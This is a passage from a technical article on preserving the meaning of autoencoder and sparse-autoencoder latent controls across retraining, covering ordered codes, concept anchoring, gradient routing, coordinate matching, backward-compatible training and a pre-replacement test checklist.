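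Replacing the old vector with its closest match in the new dictionary is riskier. At a similarity of 0.7, which many studies count as a match, the new vector has a component in the old direction with 70 per cent of the old strength and a component at right angles to it with 71 per cent. Even at 0.95, the component at right angles is 31 per cent. Whether that component matters depends on what the model represents in that direction, so the engineer has to test the new setting on real text.

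Saving a latent's vector is of little use if the latent steered poorly to begin with. Jedryszek and Crook steered Pythia-70M with randomly chosen latents and had a language model judge whether the text moved towards the concept in the label. The text did so in 6.3 per cent of attempts with the ordinary SAE and 13.0 per cent with the weight penalty, although the second figure excludes the 115 of 300 latents that had no valid description. A label based on the text that activates a latent often fails to predict how steering with that latent changes the output.

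An engineer who uses a latent as a detector, for example to flag text about a certain topic, has to save more than one vector. In a TopK SAE, a latent is active only if it is among the $k$ largest, so its activation depends on all the other latents. Reproducing the old activations exactly requires running the old encoder alongside the new one.

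## Keeping controls usable after retraining

A saved steering vector still works after someone retrains the SAE. But when a designer retrains a wing model or an instrument, the decoder changes, and the old slider values no longer produce the same results. The designer can make training produce the same axes every time, match the new coordinates to the old ones afterwards, or preserve the parts of the old model that the saved slider values depend on.

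### Ordered axes

Schreiber and colleagues call their ordered autoencoder ODIN (Orthogonal Dendritic Intrinsic Network). If the code has $k$ coordinates, the decoder rebuilds each input $k$ times: from the first coordinate alone, then from the first two, and so on, with the remaining coordinates set to zero. Training minimises

$$\sum_{x}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \big\lVert x - g(z_1,\dots,z_j,0,\dots,0) \big\rVert^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_{i<j} S_{ij}^2, \qquad S_{ij} = \sum_x z_i z_j .$$

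The first part favours codes that put the most useful information first, and the second discourages overlap between coordinates.

The researchers tested ODIN on a diamond thermometer. Certain defects in diamond glow under laser light, and their spectrum changes with temperature. The researchers recorded 144,000 spectra while warming the diamond from 243 to 343 kelvin, then trained ten ODIN models and ten standard autoencoders, each with five coordinates, from different starting weights. No model received the temperatures. After training, they fitted linear formulas that predict temperature from the codes.

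| | ODIN | Standard autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Where the temperature information was | Mainly coordinate 2, in all ten runs | Scattered: coordinates 1, 3 and 5 in some runs, 2 and 4 in others |
| Coordinates needed for $R^2$ above 0.80 | The first two | 3.2 on average |
| Coordinates needed for $R^2$ above 0.90 | The first three, in nine of ten runs | 4.5 on average |

With all five coordinates, both kinds of model predicted temperature about equally well. ODIN's advantage is that it puts the information in a predictable place.

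ODIN ranks coordinates by how much they help the reconstruction, so an ordered coordinate need not be a meaningful one. Here the first coordinate followed the overall brightness of the glow, which changes the spectrum more than temperature does. When the researchers subtracted each spectrum's average before training, temperature moved to coordinate 1. The label "coordinate 2 is temperature" therefore holds when the model is retrained with a new seed, but not when the data are prepared differently. Using a steadier laser might also move temperature to another coordinate.

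The evidence for the temperature label has two further weaknesses. The temperature rose throughout the recording, so it would also correlate with anything else that drifted over time, such as the ageing of the optical fibre. The formulas also test only what coordinate 2 records, not whether changing it alone produces the spectrum of a warmer diamond. The evidence for the brightness label is better. Schreiber and colleagues varied the laser power at a fixed temperature and encoded the new spectra with a model trained on the warming data. Coordinate 1 responded strongly and the others only weakly.

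They also trained ODIN ten times on handwritten 1s and 2s, with seven coordinates. They computed an average image pattern for each coordinate, and the patterns for same-numbered coordinates had a correlation above 0.999 between runs. This comparison ignores signs, which their uniqueness theorem for linear models also leaves undetermined, so a user would still need a rule for choosing each slider's direction, such as the loudness correction Privato and colleagues built into their instrument.

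The digit coordinates were repeatable, but what they meant depended on the digit. Coordinate 1 separated 1s from 2s almost perfectly. Coordinate 2 followed the slant of the stroke among the 1s, and coordinate 3 distinguished curly bottoms from flat ones among the 2s.

### Adding one coordinate at a time

Pham, Ladjal and Newson (2020), in *PCAAE*, order the coordinates by training them in stages:

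1. Train an autoencoder with one coordinate.
2. Freeze its encoder and discard its decoder.
3. Train an encoder for the next coordinate, together with a new decoder that uses all the coordinates so far.
4. Repeat until the code is long enough.

A penalty discourages correlation between each new coordinate and the earlier ones. Every coordinate has mean 0 and variance 1, which fixes its scale.

On images of ellipses with varying diameters and rotation, the first PCAAE coordinate had a correlation of 0.97 with area. In a plain autoencoder, area was split between two coordinates, with correlations of 0.51 and 0.64. The two later PCAAE coordinates were less clear. One had a correlation of 0.61 with diagonal stretching, and the other had 0.72 with vertical or horizontal stretching. These correlations measure how readable the coordinates are, but not whether they keep the same meaning when the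 model is retrained with a different seed.

Freezing an encoder fixes how it computes a coordinate, but not the effect of moving that coordinate. Each stage trains a new decoder, so the first slider can have a different effect once the model has a second coordinate. Schreiber and colleagues add that the method is sensitive to when each stage ends, and that new coordinates often take over part of what the frozen ones explained.

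Uncorrelated coordinates can still mix features. The curved rectangle code described earlier stores $h + w^2/20$ in place of the extra height $h$. If widths are spread symmetrically around their average and independently of heights, this value is uncorrelated with the extra width $w$, so PCAAE's penalty would allow it. ODIN would discourage this code if one decoder makes all the reconstructions, because that decoder also has to draw a rectangle from width alone, with the second coordinate set to 0. For a rectangle 10 mm wider than average, the decoder would draw 60 × 25 mm under the curved code, while the best guess is 60 × 30 mm.

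### Choosing a coordinate's meaning in advance

A designer with labelled examples can decide before training what a coordinate should mean. *Attri-VAE* (2022) does this for medical images with a loss that Pati and Lerch introduced in 2021. For every pair of examples in a training batch, the loss compares the difference in a labelled attribute with the difference in a chosen coordinate. It encourages the coordinate to increase with the attribute, so the designer sets both which coordinate encodes the attribute and which direction increases it.

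The other coordinates can still carry the same attribute, so *Guided Variational Autoencoder for Disentanglement Learning* (2020) trains two classifiers. One predicts the label from the chosen coordinate, and the other predicts it from all the remaining coordinates. The encoder is trained to raise the first classifier's accuracy and lower the second's.

A few labels can be enough to give a coordinate a chosen meaning. In *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, Fraser and Wielopolski (2025) trained small autoencoders on colours, with codes of four or five numbers scaled to length 1. To make the first coordinate, $z_1$, represent red, they labelled about 83 of 96,064 training samples as red in each model and added a penalty of $1 - z_1$ for those samples only.

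To test the result, they deleted the first coordinate from a trained model. The reconstruction error rose by 0.33 for red, as intended, but also by 0.34 for cyan, the opposite of red. The labels had attracted red to one end of the axis, but nothing had kept cyan away from the other end. In a second design, they also pushed every sample away from the axis early in training, then let the labels pull red back. Deleting the coordinate then raised the error for red by 0.34 and did not change the error for cyan.

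A designer may prefer the first version, because a slider that runs from cyan to red is useful in both directions. The second is better for a control that must affect only red, but how well it works depends on the random seed. The researchers trained 60 models of each design and showed the most selective of those with the best trade-offs. They measured selectivity as the $R^2$ for predicting the damage from deleting the coordinate from a colour's similarity to red. Over all 60 models of the second design, it averaged 0.86 (standard deviation 0.15), compared with 0.98 for the model shown.

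Gradient routing assigns parts of the code by controlling which weights each example can change, without adding a penalty for each label. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) trained an autoencoder with a 32-coordinate code on handwritten digits. Every image passed through the whole code, but the digits 0 to 4 could update the encoder only through the first 16 coordinates, and 5 to 9 only through the other 16. Training also penalised large code values.

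A separate decoder trained on the second half of the code alone could draw the digits 5 to 9, but produced nearly the same blur for every digit from 0 to 4. The results barely varied over 20 runs. This is strong evidence that a designer can reserve a block of coordinates, but the 16 coordinates within each block remained free to mix.

*Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts*, a later essay on the colour experiments, describes gradient routing as closely related to anchoring, except that it restricts weight updates instead of shaping the codes directly. Both methods require knowing the important features before training, so they suit controls that users already rely on better than controls nobody has discovered yet. AESTAR's viscosity coordinate similarly got its meaning from the researchers' decision to train first on flows without viscosity.

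### Matching new coordinates to old ones

If the model has already been retrained without such constraints, the designer can compare its code with the old one. Suppose the old wing model has three named controls. The designer encodes the same 1,000 outlines with both models and correlates every old coordinate with every new one. Within each model, the coordinates are uncorrelated. The numbers are invented:

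| Old control | New coordinate 1 | New coordinate 2 | New coordinate 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thickness | 0.05 | 0.10 | −0.96 |
| Camber | 0.93 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Nose roundness | −0.10 | 0.45 | 0.08 |

One-to-one assignment matches each old control to a different new coordinate and maximises the sum of the absolute correlations. Three controls allow six assignments, and the best one has a sum of 0.96 + 0.93 + 0.45 = 2.34. For longer codes, standard algorithms find the best assignment without trying them all. Requiring different coordinates matters most for plain autoencoders, because their coordinates can be correlated, so two old controls may have the same best match.

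Thickness has moved to the third position and changed sign, while camber has moved to the first and kept its sign. The assignment must match every coordinate, so it also matches nose roundness to coordinate 2, but a correlation of 0.45 means that the two share only about 20 per cent of their variation. The designer should withdraw the nose roundness control instead of attaching its name to coordinate 2. The new model may have dropped the feature. Duan and colleagues allow for this when they compare VAEs, since one run can use a coordinate that another leaves inactive.

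Suppose an old preset sets thickness to 2, camber to −1 and nose roundness to 0.5, all in standard deviations from the average. In the new model the preset becomes (−1, 0, −2), with the unmatched coordinate left at its average. The wing should have the same thickness and camber as before, but its nose may differ.

A feature can survive retraining even if no single new dimension matches it well. As with the guitar models, adding up the squared correlations in a row gives the share of the old control that a linear formula can recover. For nose roundness this is 0.01 + 0.20 + 0.01, or about 22 per cent, so a linear map would hardly help. But if retraining had only rotated camber and nose roundness by 45 degrees, each row would add up to 1, even though neither control would closely match a single new dimension. The designer could then keep the old sliders by using a full linear map, or adapter,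 to convert their settings to the new dimensions.

Correlations compare the values that coordinates take when the models encode data, so a new coordinate can match an old one perfectly and still affect the output differently when someone changes it. In the earlier linear mixing example, the new second coordinate has a correlation of exactly 1 with height, but raising it alone also makes the rectangle narrower. The designer therefore has to decode with the new model and measure the result before reusing a label. The full matrix would convert these presets correctly.

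Neither method can restore a feature that the new code does not contain or undo a curved change of coordinates over the whole range of a slider. Both methods also need an encoder for each model and a set of examples that both encoders can process. If the old encoder is lost but the old decoder still exists, the designer can decode the saved presets with the old decoder and encode the results with the new model.

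### Preserving the old code

The safest way to preserve a preset is to keep the decoder it was made with. A program can store the old model next to the new one and open each preset with the version it came from. This fails only when the user wants to use the old preset with the new model's better quality or wider range.

Another option is to freeze the old encoder and train only a new decoder, as RAVE does in its second stage. Every existing example keeps its code, and the new decoder learns to reconstruct the examples from those codes. It cannot recover information that the encoder leaves out, and it may respond differently from the old decoder to slider settings that match no example.

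Starting from the old weights is easier but protects the controls less. In the StyleGAN2 comparison, it preserved the effects of many more channels than starting from new random weights did, but most channels still stopped affecting the part of the face they had controlled before. It is therefore worth trying, but the designer has to check each control afterwards.

Shen, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Backward-Compatible Representation Learning*, made compatibility part of the training objective. They worked on face recognition, where a program stores a code for every photograph and compares new codes with the stored ones. Replacing the model normally means encoding the whole collection again. During training, a classifier uses the code to identify the person. The researchers kept the old model's classifier fixed and trained the new model to work with it as well as with its own:

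$$L(\text{new classifier}, \text{new encoder}) + \lambda\, L(\text{old classifier}, \text{new encoder}).$$

The old model was trained on half the people in the training set, and the new one was trained on all of them. The first test was to decide whether two sets of images showed the same person, and the second was to find a person in a collection. Both scores are percentages of correct matches at a fixed, low rate of false matches.

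| Codes compared | Same person | Search |
|---|---|---|
| Old with old | 77.9 | 59.3 |
| Independently trained new with old | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| New with old, after penalising the distance between their codes | 3.1 | 0.5 |
| New with old, after training with the old classifier | 80.3 | 67.2 |
| New with new, without compatibility training | 87.0 | 76.9 |

Training with the old classifier for compatibility modestly lowered the scores when both codes came from the new model, from 87.0 to 85.4 and from 76.9 to 73.9. Compatibility could also last through several updates. A third model, trained to be compatible only with the second, worked with codes from the first. But the method failed when the new model's codes could not be negative, and when the old and new models used very different classification losses.

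These results do not show that a slider would keep its effect. A classifier can work as long as the codes identify the right person, even if they differ in ways that a decoder would turn into a visible change. *A Stationary (and Therefore Compatible) Representation is All You Need* (2026) cites later compatibility methods, many of them also for image retrieval.

An autoencoder could use its old decoder in the same way. With $f$ for encoders and $g$ for decoders, the training objective would be

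$$\lVert x - g_{\text{new}}(f_{\text{new}}(x)) \rVert^2 + \lambda\, \lVert x - g_{\text{old}}(f_{\text{new}}(x)) \rVert^2 .$$

In the rectangle example, the old code for a 58 × 24 mm rectangle is (8, −6). If the new encoder rotated its code by 45 degrees, it would produce (1.4, −9.9), which the old decoder would draw as 51.4 × 20.1 mm. The second term would penalise this error, even though the new decoder could correct it perfectly. To make room for new features, the designer could lengthen the code and give the old decoder only the original coordinates. Shen and colleagues did the equivalent when they increased their codes from 128 numbers to 256. The face experiments suggest this approach could plausibly work for sliders, but confirming it would require a test with a decoder.

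### Codes relative to examples

A code can also describe an input by its resemblance to fixed examples. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, choose a set of examples called anchors and encode them with the same model as the input. They then replace the input's code $z$ with its cosine similarity to each anchor's code $a_i$:

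$$r_i = \frac{z \cdot a_i}{\lVert z \rVert\, \lVert a_i \rVert}.$$

If an input has the code (3, 4) and two anchors have the codes (1, 0) and (0, 1), the input's relative code is (0.6, 0.8). If a second model's codes differ from these only by a rotation, reflection or even rescaling, the relative code stays the same, because the angles between inputs and anchors do not change.

The researchers trained autoencoders on four image datasets with five seeds each, then joined the encoder from one run to the decoder from another. With ordinary codes, this raised the average reconstruction error from 1.6 to 100.6. With relative codes, the error rose only from 2.8 to 8.2. For VAEs, it rose from 2.8 to 91.3 with ordinary codes and from 5.2 to 15.0 with relative codes. Relative codes made the encoders and decoders largely interchangeable, but reconstruction within a single model was somewhat worse.

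But they make poor sliders. Each number measures similarity to an example, not a feature such as thickness, and a user cannot set the numbers independently. With the two anchors above, the squares of the similarities must add up to 1, so raising the first from 0.6 to 0.8 forces the second down from 0.8 to 0.6. No input has the relative code (0.9, 0.9). Cosine similarity also discards the length of the code, so a rectangle 3 mm wider and 4 mm taller than average has the same relative code as one 6 mm wider and 8 mm taller.

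Privato and colleagues rejected relative codes for their instrument partly because the new latent space would mean something different from that of either original model. The decoder must also be trained on relative codes, so the method cannot fix existing models. Even for new models, it relies on retraining to preserve angles. Retraining the thin-airfoil autoencoders did not preserve them exactly, because it stretched the codes more in one direction than in the other.

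### A test before replacing a model

Whichever method the designer chooses, the test should use the finished controls, including any changes of sign, scale or order:

1. **Train several seeds.** Keep the data and settings fixed, match each run to the current model and count how often each control returns. A control that fails in one run out of four would still pass five runs in a row about 24 per cent of the time, and ten in a row about 6 per cent. Locatello and colleagues used 50 seeds per setting, which few projects can afford, but two are too few to support a claim of stability.
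2. **Hold back some examples.** Fit the matching or the matrix on one set of examples and score it on another. With only 20 examples and 32 unrelated new coordinates, the best match for an old control will typically reach a correlation of about 0.5 by chance.
3. **Run traversals from many starting points.** Move each control from several hundred codes, not just the average one, and measure the named property along with those that should stay constant. Include the settings that users have saved, because sliders can produce combinations that no encoded example contains.
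4. **Replay the saved settings.** Decode each preset with the old model, convert it, and decode it with the new one. Measure the worst differences as well as the average, then let experienced users compare the results without knowing which model made them. They should also repeat their usual movements, since players of Stacco sometimes preferred the unadapted model even when the adapted one sounded closer to the original.
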